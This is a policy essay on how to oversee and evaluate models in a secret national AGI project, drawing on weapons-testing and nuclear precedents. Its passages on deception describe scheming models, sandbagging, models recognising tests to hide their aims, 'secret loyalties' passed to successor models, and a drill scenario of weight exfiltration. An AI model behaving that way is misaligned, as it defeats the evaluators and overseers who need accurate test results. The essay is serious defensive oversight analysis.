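For emergencies she proposes a version of CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president and other top officials. In its first year it cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. An AGI version would send a warning to the president and the project's safety bodies at the same time, so the director could not hold it back or rewrite it. However, a 1979 document describes a version of CRITIC in which any official could write a warning but only the NSA could send it on. The project would need a rule that barred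 the NSA from delaying or withholding warnings.

### Four checkpoints and a board

A checkpoint is a stage of development that may not be passed without an approved assessment. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests four, with a safety case at each:

1. Before pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from enormous quantities of data. There is no model to test yet, so the case rests on forecasts and on the plan for the run. Delay leaves expensive chips idle unless the project has other work for them.
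2. After pre-training and before post-training, the phase in which developers shape the model's behaviour and improve particular skills. Assessors can now test a real model, although its behaviour may still change considerably.
3. Before internal use, when the project's own staff start to rely on the model for research or other work.
4. Before wider permissions, such as access to new data, more computing power or the internet.

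A secret project might never reach public release, which many people think of as the decisive moment. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that the most advanced systems will first exist inside the organizations that build them. They worry most that developers will use a "scheming" model, one that covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend, for AI research. Such a model could influence its successors and gain access to more resources before anyone noticed. Their report is about companies, but they say many of the same concerns would apply to a government project.

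Anthropic is testing a rule that when a newly trained model advances the frontier, the company waits 14 days before using it to improve later models. During the wait, it may use the model for safety and security research once it judges internal use safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for legislation to include such limits. He has in mind a wait of 60 to 90 days that a regulator could extend, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). If a national project trained two such models a year, the longer wait would keep its newest model out of capability research for between a third and half of the year. A 14-day wait would delay that research far less but leave little time to investigate a worrying result.

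The fourth checkpoint could also require a lot of work, because permissions may change every week. Leaders might split one large expansion into many small ones, each too minor to justify a full safety case. The board could respond by assessing all of a model's permissions together at fixed intervals.

The board in this design is a civilian body of technical experts with legal power to approve or refuse. Congress would create it, and the president and Senate might choose its members much as they do for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts this with the Manhattan Project's Interim Committee, which took non-binding advice from four physicists who were not full members. Her board would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as the project's on-site contractors.

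A simple majority could settle minor and reversible matters, such as approving a new test, but passing a checkpoint would need a supermajority. On a board of five with a two-thirds rule, four members would have to agree, so a president who appointed three loyalists could not pass a model with their votes alone. But any two members could block a model, so a foreign government that had recruited or blackmailed two of them could delay the whole project while they appeared merely careful. If the rule counted only sitting members, a president could also weaken it by leaving the sceptics' seats empty.

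Finding suitable board members would be hard. In a survey of 111 AI experts that Hastings-Woodhouse cites, most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, so a good record in machine learning research does not guarantee that someone can judge a safety case. She suggests recruiting from safety research organizations and among people who have tested defence technology. She would also limit the board to technical safety and leave strategy to others, but she admits that the line between the two is unclear and that fear of falling behind could affect how much risk members tolerate without their noticing.

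### Who can stop a training run

Some dangers might require action before a board could meet. A model in training could try to break out of its computing environment or manipulate the people who supervise it, and junior technical staff would probably notice first. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any of them order an immediate halt to the training run. A designated colleague would carry out the order, and would have no contact with the model while on duty in case it had learned to manipulate people.

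Longer pauses would need more senior approval. Within an hour, the person who stopped the run might have to give written reasons to the internal compliance team and a separate risk monitoring team. If those teams found the threat credible, it would go to the board and a senior executive branch official within several more hours. The board would decide whether to resume the run if nobody had settled it at a lower level. The president could also order an immediate halt. Less urgent concerns could go to a dissent panel.

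Toyota has a similar rule: any production-line worker who suspects a fault can pull a cord to stop the line. A mistaken stop there loses some production, but in a national project, a foreign agent or an employee who opposed the project could use the same power to slow it down. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts some of this risk and limits it by requiring senior approval after an hour. A saboteur who stopped a run for one hour every day would make the project lose about 4 percent of its training time, plus the time needed to restart, and would soon attract attention. A convincing false alarm is more dangerous, because she suggests that resuming after a pause might itself need a supermajority, in which case the saboteur would have to worry only a minority of the board to keep the run paused.

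Her alternative is to let staff request a pause and have the compliance or risk team decide quickly. This would stop most sabotage, but a tired or obedient reviewer could refuse a justified request. Which rule is better depends partly on how fast a model could get out of control. Some researchers think an AI could improve itself to far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes. Hastings-Woodhouse calls this speculative but not thoroughly rebutted. If they are right, even a short review could be too slow. If dangerous changes take days, a review would add little risk. Until the project has better evidence, she would give everyone the power to stop a run, and the added safety seems worth losing an hour of training.

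### The access a finding depends on

An assessor who can only question the finished model learns little about how it was developed. Forethought wants auditors to see the model's internal workings, its training data and the code behind both, including that code's change history. It also wants trusted outsiders to know who uses the model, for what, and with how much computing power. Together with Hastings-Woodhouse's rules on access to staff, these form a fairly complete list of the access assessors need.

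| Access | What assessors could find out | Cost or risk to the project |
|---|---|---|
| The model without its filters | The most it can do, and how it behaves when nothing restrains it | This is the most useful version to steal or misuse |
| Training data, code and records of changes | Whether builders trained it on the tests or gave it a hidden aim | A rival could copy the methods |
| Logs of internal use | What the model does in real work, and for whom | The logs may reveal secret operations |
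| Computing power, and records of its use | Whether the builders' results hold up, and whether there were unreported training runs | Testing takes chips away from research |
| Interviews with staff | Doubts and failed tests that never reached a report | Interviews take time, and could expose people who speak frankly |

The project could reduce these risks without refusing access. Forethought suggests that people use an unfiltered model only through a system that records every request, and that access might require permission from several people. Assessors could also work on copies they cannot change, so a spy among them might learn secrets but could not tamper with the model itself.

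Amodei wants evaluators inside AI companies to have employee-like access, and says Anthropic has begun working with some. In a classified project, most employees would be shut out of most compartments, so an assessor with an ordinary employee's or contractor's access might see very little. A safer rule would give assessors access to every compartment that holds part of the model's training, testing or use.

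### Why test results can't settle the question

Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can develop "situational awareness", which includes the ability to tell whether they are being tested or in real use. A model with this ability might give assessors falsely reassuring results by hiding its aims during tests, or by deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

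Assessors learn little from a test that a deceptive model can usually recognize. Suppose, for illustration, that they think there is a 10 percent chance that a model is hiding harmful aims. A harmless model always passes their test, and a deceptive one passes only when it recognizes the test, which it does nine times in ten. If the model passes, the chance that it is deceptive falls only to about 9 percent. If a deceptive model recognized the test only half the time, a pass would lower the chance to about 5 percent.

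More testing helps only if the tests differ enough. If the same model had a separate nine-in-ten chance of recognizing each of twenty tests, passing them all would bring the chance of deception down to about 1 percent. But if one feature, such as an unusually tidy set of files, revealed that all twenty were tests, the last nineteen would add nothing. In both cases, the project's leaders could truthfully report that the model had passed twenty tests.

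This is why the other kinds of access matter. Logs show what a model did in real work, where there may be no sign of a test. Training records can show whether someone rewarded it for looking good to evaluators, and a study of its internal workings might reveal that it represents tests and real tasks differently. None of these methods is certain to work. Logs may come too late, since they exist only once the model is in use, and researchers still can't fully interpret the internal workings of large models. Using these methods together does make deception harder, because the model would have to avoid detection by several of them at once.

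The project would be tempted to have AI read the material because there is so much of it. Forethought thinks an audit by the leading project would be unreliable, in part because the auditing systems might be compromised. Its main concern is a "secret loyalty", in which a model appears to serve an institution but works for one person. A director with a largely automated workforce could order it to build such a loyalty into the next model. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successors, including the one that later carries out the audit. An auditing model with this loyalty might conceal what it found.

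The same problem would arise without a plot if a model developed harmful aims by accident and its successor inherited them. It also affects the part of Hastings-Woodhouse's design that would let the risk monitoring team use the project's own models to forecast danger, if the board agreed.

Auditing with a different model would help, but that model might not be capable enough. If several developers were at about the same level, one company's AI could check another's. A national project far ahead of everyone else would have only weaker outside models, which might miss what a stronger one had concealed. Forethought is writing about systems well beyond today's, and says that current attempts to train models to deceive are basic and easy to detect, and that detection methods will improve too. For now, an audit with the project's own AI can still be useful if people recheck a sample of its work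 and nobody counts the result as an independent finding.

### Whether a single project would keep its thresholds

Hastings-Woodhouse sees an important advantage in a government monopoly. Companies that promise to stop at a dangerous threshold must worry that a less careful competitor will carry on. A single national project would have no domestic competitors, so it could set one list of thresholds without this worry.

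Anthropic's experience seems to support her. The first version of its safety policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped that pledge. NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy warns that if only careful developers paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

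Even the old pledge let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it, as Hastings-Woodhouse had noted five months earlier. Anthropic was also under pressure from the government that week. NDTV reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given the company until Friday to allow unrestricted military use of its technology or risk losing its government contract. That dispute was about how the military could use the models, so it doesn't explain the change of policy. But a national project would work for the same customer and have much less freedom to refuse its demands.

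The bigger difficulty is that the project would still be competing with China. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that when tests are inconclusive, fear of foreign adversaries might lead a project to accept some risk of catastrophe. Kaplan's argument applies equally to a president who believes that Chinese laboratories are advancing rapidly. According to Quartz, Anthropic said in June 2026 that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever continued during a pause could take the lead.

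Congress can also address rivalry among American companies without creating a monopoly, by imposing the same rules on all of them. Amodei wants Congress to let officials block training or internal use that fails to meet safety standards. Nobody can impose common rules on the United States and China unless both agree. A single American project would therefore end the domestic race, which American law could already control, but not the race with China.

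The larger a project's lead, the longer it can delay without losing it. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its makers intend). Amodei called this a substantial delay and said the American lead over Chinese models was rarely more than six to twelve months, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) on Freedom Bunker, a site that republishes news and commentary. With a lead of that length, a national project could take four to eight six-week delays before losing it, if Chinese developers kept up their pace and stole nothing. A pause until someone could write a full safety case might last much longer.

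Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a separate body track Chinese progress, because the builders would have a reason to exaggerate it. She points out that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed their own haste on mistaken beliefs about German and Soviet progress.

Companies have sometimes paused despite the competition. Besides Anthropic's delay, OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face break-in. But in these cases the company's leaders decided when to stop and could decide when to start again. A threshold is meant to bind leaders when they would rather continue, but Anthropic could remove its threshold because it had written it. Anthropic then revised the new policy three more times by the end of May, according to its list of versions.

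A president could change a project's internal rules just as easily. Congress could make this harder by requiring by law the board's approval before the project passes a checkpoint, while letting the board update the technical thresholds as tests improve. This would protect the thresholds from an impatient president. It would protect them less if people in Washington generally believed that China was about to win, because Congress might then want to remove them too.

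## A separate evaluation team and its reporting line

The board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would vote on whether a model may pass a checkpoint. Its few members could not test the model themselves, so they would rely on a permanent staff of evaluators to run the tests, question the builders and write up the findings. The project's founders would have to decide where these evaluators work and who receives their reports.

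### Where the evaluators could work

One option is to keep the evaluators inside the project but have them report to someone who is not responsible for finishing the model. They would hear about training runs during planning and could ask engineers about odd results the same day. But the project's director would probably still control their budget and promotions, and some evaluators would hope to move to better jobs in development.

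Evaluators in another agency would have a different boss. This helped the State Department's intelligence bureau reject the majority view of Iraq's nuclear program in 2002. However, an outside agency would have to negotiate access to each compartment, and it might have a stake in the result. An agency that wanted to use the model for spying would be reluctant to recommend delay, while one that competed with the project for money might be too eager to find fault.

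Congress could also create a new body by statute. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons facilities. It has up to five members, no more than three of them from one party, and the law requires them to be respected experts in nuclear safety. The department must give the board access and respond to its recommendations, but may reject them. A president could not abolish such a body by memo. But Congress would have to pass a law about a project that few members might know about, and the new agency would need time to hire staff and get them clearances.

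The founders could combine these options. For example, the Pentagon's weapons testers work inside the department whose weapons they judge, but a statute sets out their powers.

The evaluators' location matters less if the wrong person receives their findings. If only the project director received a report, the director could delay it until after the decision it was meant to inform. A president would be harder to bypass, but might read only an aide's summary and might have a large stake in the project's success. If the evaluators reported only to Congress, the builders would soon treat them as opponents and tell them as little as possible. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes sending reports of dangerous capabilities to the board, chosen officials in the executive branch, the internal auditors and a risk monitoring team. Anyone who wanted to suppress or rewrite a finding would then know that others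 had the original.

### Separating the estimate from the decision

Her risk monitoring team addresses an older problem. In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published a report on how federal agencies assess risk, mainly from hazardous chemicals. The report distinguished risk assessment, which is describing how large a danger is, from risk management, which is deciding what to do about it. Managing a risk involves value judgements, such as how much illness is acceptable in return for a cheap pesticide. An assessment should be as accurate as possible regardless of those judgements.

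Hastings-Woodhouse explains that when agencies fail to separate assessing a risk from deciding whether to accept it, they can distort their view of the risk and make others doubt the assessment. An official who has already decided that a danger is worth accepting has a motive to see it as small. Even if the official resists that motive, opponents of the decision have reason to distrust the estimate.

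The 1983 report recommended that agencies keep risk assessment distinct from risk management, but it did not recommend separate staffs, because assessors and managers might then communicate less. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes of AGI and the pressure from international rivalry justify a separate team that only estimates risk. The board, the safety teams and the project's leaders would decide whether to train or use a model. The teams would meet weekly to stay in touch.

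At each checkpoint, the risk monitoring team would estimate the probability of every serious harm that going ahead might cause, such as losing control of the model or enabling large-scale misuse. It would also estimate the overall catastrophic risk and, separately, the existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's future. The team would forecast risk several stages ahead so that leaders could anticipate problems before paying for the next training run.

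A probability is harder to soften than a phrase such as "probably safe", because a leader who wanted 5 percent to become 1 percent would have to ask somebody to change the number. But nobody has an established method for producing such numbers, and Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that experts and professional forecasters disagree enormously about AI catastrophe. If half the team said 2 percent and the other half 20 percent, an average of 11 percent would hide the disagreement and the reasons for it, which are the most useful things the board could learn. Leaders can also bargain over a single figure, as the American command did over enemy strength in Vietnam. The team would do better to report the range, with the reasons for the highest and lowest estimates.

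The 1983 worry about communication is also more serious for AI than for chemicals. A toxicologist can study a pesticide without talking to its manufacturer every day, but the first signs that a model is behaving strangely may be a few odd lines in a log that only the engineers have read. So it seems best for the risk team to have a different boss from the engineers but work in the same building.

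Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes a separate internal audit team. It would check whether staff followed the safety rules and try to show how the project's safety methods could fail. Her example is Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which tries to break the company's own methods and evaluations. The separation would matter if the risk team's low estimate of risk depended on a safeguard that the auditors had just broken.

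### Warnings that can't wait for a report

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a version of CRITIC for dangers too urgent to wait for a checkpoint report. Its warnings would reach the president and the project's safety bodies at the same time. In the 1979 system, an automated network also gave warnings priority over less urgent traffic. She would let contractors as well as officials write warnings, since many of the project's engineers might not be government employees.

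The officials who receive warnings would need practice. The State Department runs regular CRITIC exercises that aim to deliver a message in under ten minutes, and Hastings-Woodhouse suggests similar drills for dangerous AI capabilities. A drill might begin with a mock warning that a model had copied its weights to an outside computer. It would test whether the message arrived and whether the official on duty overnight knew what weights were and whom to call.

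CRITIC suits events better than judgements. An evaluator can report in a short message that the model has opened a connection it was told not to open, but can't explain a flaw in the reasoning of a 200-page safety case that way. Recipients who got many messages about such flaws would also start to ignore them. The project would therefore need an ordinary reporting line as well.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the NSA could run the alert system because it already manages secret communications. But the agency might also be one of the main users of the project's models. If the board could read a log of every warning staff submitted, it could at least discover when the NSA had held one back.

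### The Pentagon's weapons testers

The most useful precedent for an ordinary reporting line is the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office Congress created in 1983. Operational testing means trying a weapon in the field, under realistic combat conditions, to learn whether typical troops could use it effectively. According to an August 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, the scandals that led to the office's creation included malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam and failed tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun.

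The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* and a related section on testing cover all five parts of independence. The armed services run tests and must report the results to the director, who can send observers.

| Part of independence | What the law provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | The president appoints the director on fitness alone, with the Senate's consent, and must tell Congress the reasons for a removal | The duty to give reasons does not cover deputies |
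| Budget | The office must have sufficient staff, and the secretary of defense must request sufficient money | The law sets no minimum number |
| Access | The director may see all records and data that the director considers necessary | Staff still need time, expertise and secure rooms |
| Reporting line | The director may go straight to the secretary, and the annual report goes to the secretary and Congress at the same time | The secretary remains the director's superior |
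| Text | Congress receives the same test report as the secretary | The secretary may add comments |

The U.S. Code requires a report on a major weapon to reach the congressional defense committees "in precisely the same form and with precisely the same content" as the secretary's copy. This makes it difficult to give Congress a milder version, as the CIA gave the public in 2002. The heads of the armed services, who are responsible for the weapons, may comment on the annual report but cannot edit it. Their comments go in an appendix, and the director sets the deadline for them and can issue the report without them.

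The law also limits the director to giving advice on developmental testing, which engineers use to find and fix faults while they are still designing a weapon. AI evaluators would face the same conflict of interest as a director who ran that testing if they spent months helping the builders repair a model and then had to judge whether the repairs had worked.

The Pentagon may not move a major weapon beyond low-rate production until the secretary and the committees have received the director's report. The report does not have to be favourable, so a secretary can approve full production of a weapon that performs badly. A comparable rule for AGI would require leaders to receive a finding before they passed a checkpoint, but only a board with the power to refuse approval could make them act on it.

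### How the office lost most of its staff

In late April 2025 the Pentagon's testing office added Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence system, to the list of programs it would oversee. Days later the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting group, asked the office for a meeting. Officials told Bertrand (2025, *Hegseth gutted Pentagon office that said it would oversee testing*) that the group's representatives seemed surprised by how much of the office's work the law required. Musk's company SpaceX was competing for a role in Golden Dome.

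On May 27 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) put the office's senior civilian leaders on leave immediately and ended its contractor support within a week. Hegseth said he made the cuts because an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

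A defense official told Bertrand that the administration was worried about what independent oversight of Golden Dome might uncover. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, said the cuts appeared retaliatory. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said they were unrelated to Golden Dome. The timing is suspicious, but the administration was cutting staff in many other agencies too, and Golden Dome was too new to have produced an embarrassing test result. The Pentagon could have strengthened its case by releasing the internal review. In August 2026, Warren and her colleagues were still asking for the analysis behind the cuts.

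Accounts of the office's earlier size differ. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put it at 94 people, including military personnel. Warren's letter cites 126 authorized civilian posts, a figure from *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates spending and programs for Congress. An appendix to the same audit lists only 89. On any of these counts, the office lost more than half its people. By January 2026 it had recovered to 45 civilian posts.

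The number of programs on its oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, although GAO says several factors contributed. The space and strategic warfare team went from 14 posts to three, then back to nine.

GAO also found less obvious damage, which Warren's letter describes in detail:

- The remaining officers took on extra programs, some of them in fields they didn't know.
- For about two months they had no access to the central store of test data, because the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization, managed it under a contract.
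- They had less access to the secure rooms needed for classified work.
- The office lost the senior civilians whose rank had helped it argue with the military leaders of weapons programs.

These losses made it harder for the staff to use the office's legal right to see everything. An AI evaluator with permission to examine every training record would also find that permission harder to use without computing power, a secure room or a colleague who could interpret the records.

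The reorganization streamlined some processes, according to GAO. The auditors also warned of a greater risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults, though they did not find that the cuts had caused any particular weapon to fail. Such a failure might take years to appear, and it would be hard to trace to the cuts because the test that could have provided the evidence would not have been carried out properly.

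The audit also exposed an oversight gap that matters more for a secret AI project than the staff numbers do. GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of classified programs and of those on the "middle tier" route, which the Pentagon uses to develop and field some systems quickly. That route is outside the office's formal mandate, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts were on the oversight list in February 2026, and GAO raised the possibility that the services were using fast routes to avoid testing. A national AGI project would be both classified and rushed, so unless a statute named it, its leaders might avoid evaluation by choosing a program category that the office isn't required to oversee.

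In December 2025, Congress responded to the cuts with a defense law that requires the secretary to request enough money for the office and authorizes the director to hire help from government-funded research centres. The law also requires the director to make sure that testing supports the objectives of the Pentagon's system for buying weapons. A future secretary could cite that duty when asking for quicker tests.

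In July 2026 the office's new director, Amy Henninger, withdrew 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public view. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into a detailed picture of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). This is a real danger, though foreign governments had already had up to 25 years to download the reports. In Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), Gabe Murphy of the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense objected that Congress would have less information to work with. But the law still requires the director to send Congress an unclassified version, so the larger loss is probably to outside experts, who could previously read the reports and tell Congress what it had missed.

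Hegseth weakened the office without changing a finding or repealing any of the director's powers. For an AGI project, a law guaranteeing evaluators a fixed share of the project's budget and computing power would protect them better than a promise of "sufficient" resources. Their resources would also grow with the amount of work they had to check.

### The nuclear laboratories' annual letters

The government assesses its nuclear weapons in a different way, which relies on the people who design them. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, so it needed another way to tell whether ageing warheads were still safe and would still work. Congress later put an annual assessment into law. It has five main steps:

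1. Scientists at the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, assess each type of weapon using inspections, experiments and computer models.
2. A "red team" of experts at each laboratory challenges the assessment and looks for mistakes.
3. Each laboratory's director reports a personal judgement, including whether an explosive test is needed to settle any doubt, and summarizes what the red team found. The head of Strategic Command, who would direct the weapons in a war, reports separately.
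4. The secretaries of energy and defense send these reports to the president unchanged. They can add their own comments and conclusions.
5. The president forwards the material to Congress.

A cabinet secretary who disagrees with a laboratory director must do so in a separate document, and the president can compare the two. The director also cannot easily ignore the red team, because its main objections are submitted with the director's judgement. The separate report from Strategic Command is also useful, because a commander who may have to rely on a weapon has a strong reason to want its faults found. In an AGI project, the intelligence or military unit that planned to use a model could write a similar report.

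This arrangement is weak because each red team works for the director whose assessment it challenges, and each director runs a laboratory that depends on government money for its weapons work. Having more than one laboratory helps, because Los Alamos and Livermore both design nuclear explosives and can check each other's work. A single national AGI project might have no comparable project to check its work. The government could keep two development teams for this purpose, but it would have to divide its best researchers and its chips between them.

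Nuclear weapons also change slowly. Scientists have studied the same basic designs for decades, so a yearly letter is usually enough. An AGI project might replace its leading model several times a year, so its evaluators would have to write at every checkpoint and would know each model far less well. Sending signed findings upward unaltered would still work at that pace.

### When the government is also the developer

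Government evaluators already test AI models, but the models belong to private companies. The US Commerce Department's testing centre works with developers by agreement. The UK AI Security Institute, part of Britain's technology ministry, also relies on developers' cooperation to test advanced models and cannot stop a release. It is better placed than its American counterpart to report problems with an American model, because the British government has less at stake in that model's success.

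The NSA has a more powerful role under Executive Order 14409, since it helps set the secret benchmarks and decides which models meet them. A policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) objects that no outside expert could catch the mistake if the NSA delayed a harmless model or missed a dangerous one.

*IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, by Rosen and O'Brien, collects related objections from their colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Theo Bearman noted that outside evaluators had already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them. O'Brien wanted the NSA to consider models that companies use internally and never release. Most of a secret project's models would be of this kind.

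The FAS memo proposes that federally funded research centres do the testing. These are nonprofit or university-run organizations that work mainly for the government and already have cleared staff and secure buildings. A centre would test each model against the secret benchmarks, keep complete logs, and report whether the model exceeded the threshold, fell short of it, or had an undetermined result. The NSA director would still make the final decision. The memo suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million for each later year.

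"Undetermined" is a valuable option because an evaluator who can only pass or fail a model may feel obliged to pass it when the evidence is thin. The argument for the centres' independence is that AI companies do not control their income. This is a good argument while the companies build the models, but in a national project the government would pay both the builders and the testers, possibly through the same department. One of the centres in the memo belongs to the Institute for Defense Analyses, whose support for the weapons testers Hegseth ended with a week's notice.

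Evaluating a government developer would have some advantages. A president could order a national project to open its records, so access would not depend on a company's consent. Evaluators could also start work before training began instead of receiving a finished model for 30 days.

A national project would remove the separation between evaluator and developer that makes today's arrangement tolerable. If the Commerce Department's centre reports that a company's model is dangerous, the company has to explain itself, and the officials who ordered the test can claim that the system worked. If evaluators reported the same thing about a national project's model, the government itself would have to explain. The project's director and the head of evaluation would both take their case to the president, who had approved the project and perhaps promised a completion date. The director would probably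 have more staff, more money and more good news to report.

Moving the evaluators to another department would not change this, because the president can dismiss the head of that department as well. But the president cannot dismiss members of Congress, and some of them will belong to the other party, so the finding should go to Congress and the president at the same time and in the same words.

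## Bringing in cleared outside reviewers

Evaluators who work for the government depend on it for their careers, even if their boss has no stake in the project. A cleared outside reviewer is an expert from outside the government who holds the clearances needed to examine the project. A university physicist or a retired weapons designer has less to lose by reporting bad news, and may notice an assumption that everyone inside has stopped questioning.

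The government would still control most of the review. It would choose the reviewers, clear them, and decide what they may see, who can edit and read their report, and whether anyone has to respond to it. A leader who wanted a favourable finding could use any of these decisions to get one.

### Choosing reviewers for their views

In 1976 the CIA let outsiders write a rival to its own estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of private citizens, believed that the agencies were playing down the Soviet threat and had pressed for a competing assessment. George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, agreed. Three panels of outsiders received secret information that the agencies' own analysts used. One panel studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and another studied Soviet defences against low-flying bombers. The third studied what Soviet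 leaders wanted, and is the one people usually mean by "Team B".

Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel on Soviet aims. The organizers deliberately chose members who took a darker view of the Soviet Union than the agencies did. One was Daniel Graham, by then a retired general, who had argued for the low count of enemy forces in Vietnam. The panel concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking military superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. Some of its more specific claims were badly wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice the actual number. It also found no evidence that the Soviet Union had a system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, but suggested that one might have been deployed anyway.

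Pipes replied to critics that a competing team is supposed to argue the other side. He thought the agencies had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders saw nuclear war as Americans did. Defenders also pointed out, correctly, that the agencies had underestimated the growth of the Soviet missile force in the late 1960s. These are good reasons to have a competing team, but they don't justify choosing only one kind of competitor. Nobody appointed a panel of people who thought the agencies overestimated the Soviet threat, so the exercise could push the estimate in only one direction.

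The leaders of an AGI project could invite distinguished researchers who had long said that fears about AI were exaggerated. Each might be competent and sincere, but the panel would still be one-sided. Opponents of the project could also fill a panel with people who already wanted to stop it. Congress could make a one-sided panel less likely by dividing the appointments among the two parties and a scientific body such as the National Academy of Sciences, although some members might then simply defend the position of whoever appointed them.

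A government can also take over choosing the members of an existing body. Cary's *‘Highly disrespectful.’ White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford* describes how the Energy Department did this to a citizens' board that advises on cleaning up the Hanford nuclear site in Washington state. Environmental groups, tribes, unions and local governments used to nominate their own representatives. Now White House officials are expected to pick 20 members from 25 applicants. The department said the change would ensure continuity and efficiency, while the director of a local watchdog group said it had removed "anyone who ever pushes back". A president could change the selection of a secret panel in the same way, and few people would know, although the Hanford board only gives advice and is not a panel of cleared experts.

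### Clearances as leverage

Outside reviewers can't start without a clearance. A standard background check can take months or even years, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, and by some counts nearly half of the best AI researchers come originally from China. The article is about staffing a secret project, but reviewers would need similar checks. The project's leaders could exclude an unwelcome reviewer without rejecting the application, by leaving it in the queue while the project trained and replaced several models. If they needed a panel quickly, they could choose people who already had clearances, many of whom would work for the government or its contractors.

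Officials can also take a clearance away. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during World War II, later chaired the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons. In October 1949 they recommended against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman decided to go ahead. The commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December 1953 and revoked it the following June, one day before it would have expired with his consulting contract.

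Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's past links with Communists, and he had lied to security officers about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union, so the commission had security grounds to cite for its decision to revoke his clearance. But the charges also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The Energy Department annulled the decision in 2022 because of a flawed process. Oppenheimer had been dead for 55 years by then, and two generations of scientific advisers had known that they could lose their clearance after giving unwelcome advice.

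Reviewers would have little protection in court if they were refused a clearance or lost one. In 1988 the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* that nobody has a right to a clearance, and judges have been reluctant to question the reasons for a refusal. Presidents can also revoke clearances in groups, as Trump did in January 2025 when he ordered that dozens of former intelligence officials lose theirs over a public letter they had signed in 2020.

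Whoever controls security clearances has leverage over outside reviewers. A project could reduce this leverage by clearing a pool of reviewers before it needed them. An agency with no stake in the project could decide on revocations and send its reasons to Congress. A reviewer could keep working while appealing a revocation, unless suspected of spying. A president could still override these rules unless they were in a statute, and perhaps even then, because presidents claim constitutional authority over classified information.

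### The nuclear safety board and its access

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which is outside the Energy Department, has reviewed the safety of American nuclear weapons plants for more than three decades. Sosson (2026) writes in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* that Congress authorized the board in 1988 because of growing concern about how well the department was protecting workers and the public. The secretary of energy both operates and regulates these plants, much as the head of a national AGI project might both build a model and approve it. The board, whose members must come from civilian life, advises the secretary in both roles.

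On paper, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has very good access. The law requires the Secretary of Energy to give it "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever facilities, people and information it considers necessary. In an April letter to the secretary, the board (2026) explained that he may turn away an individual only if they lack the right clearance or don't need the access to do their job.

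The department has tried to narrow this right before. In May 2018 it issued an order that sharply limited the board's access to the contractors who run the sites, according to Defense Daily's *Federal safety board details fears lost access nuclear weapons sites*. In the order, the department also claimed that it could decide what fell within the board's jurisdiction. Congress strengthened the wording of the law in December 2019 and in 2021 told the two agencies to write down how they would work together. They signed a memorandum in February 2022.

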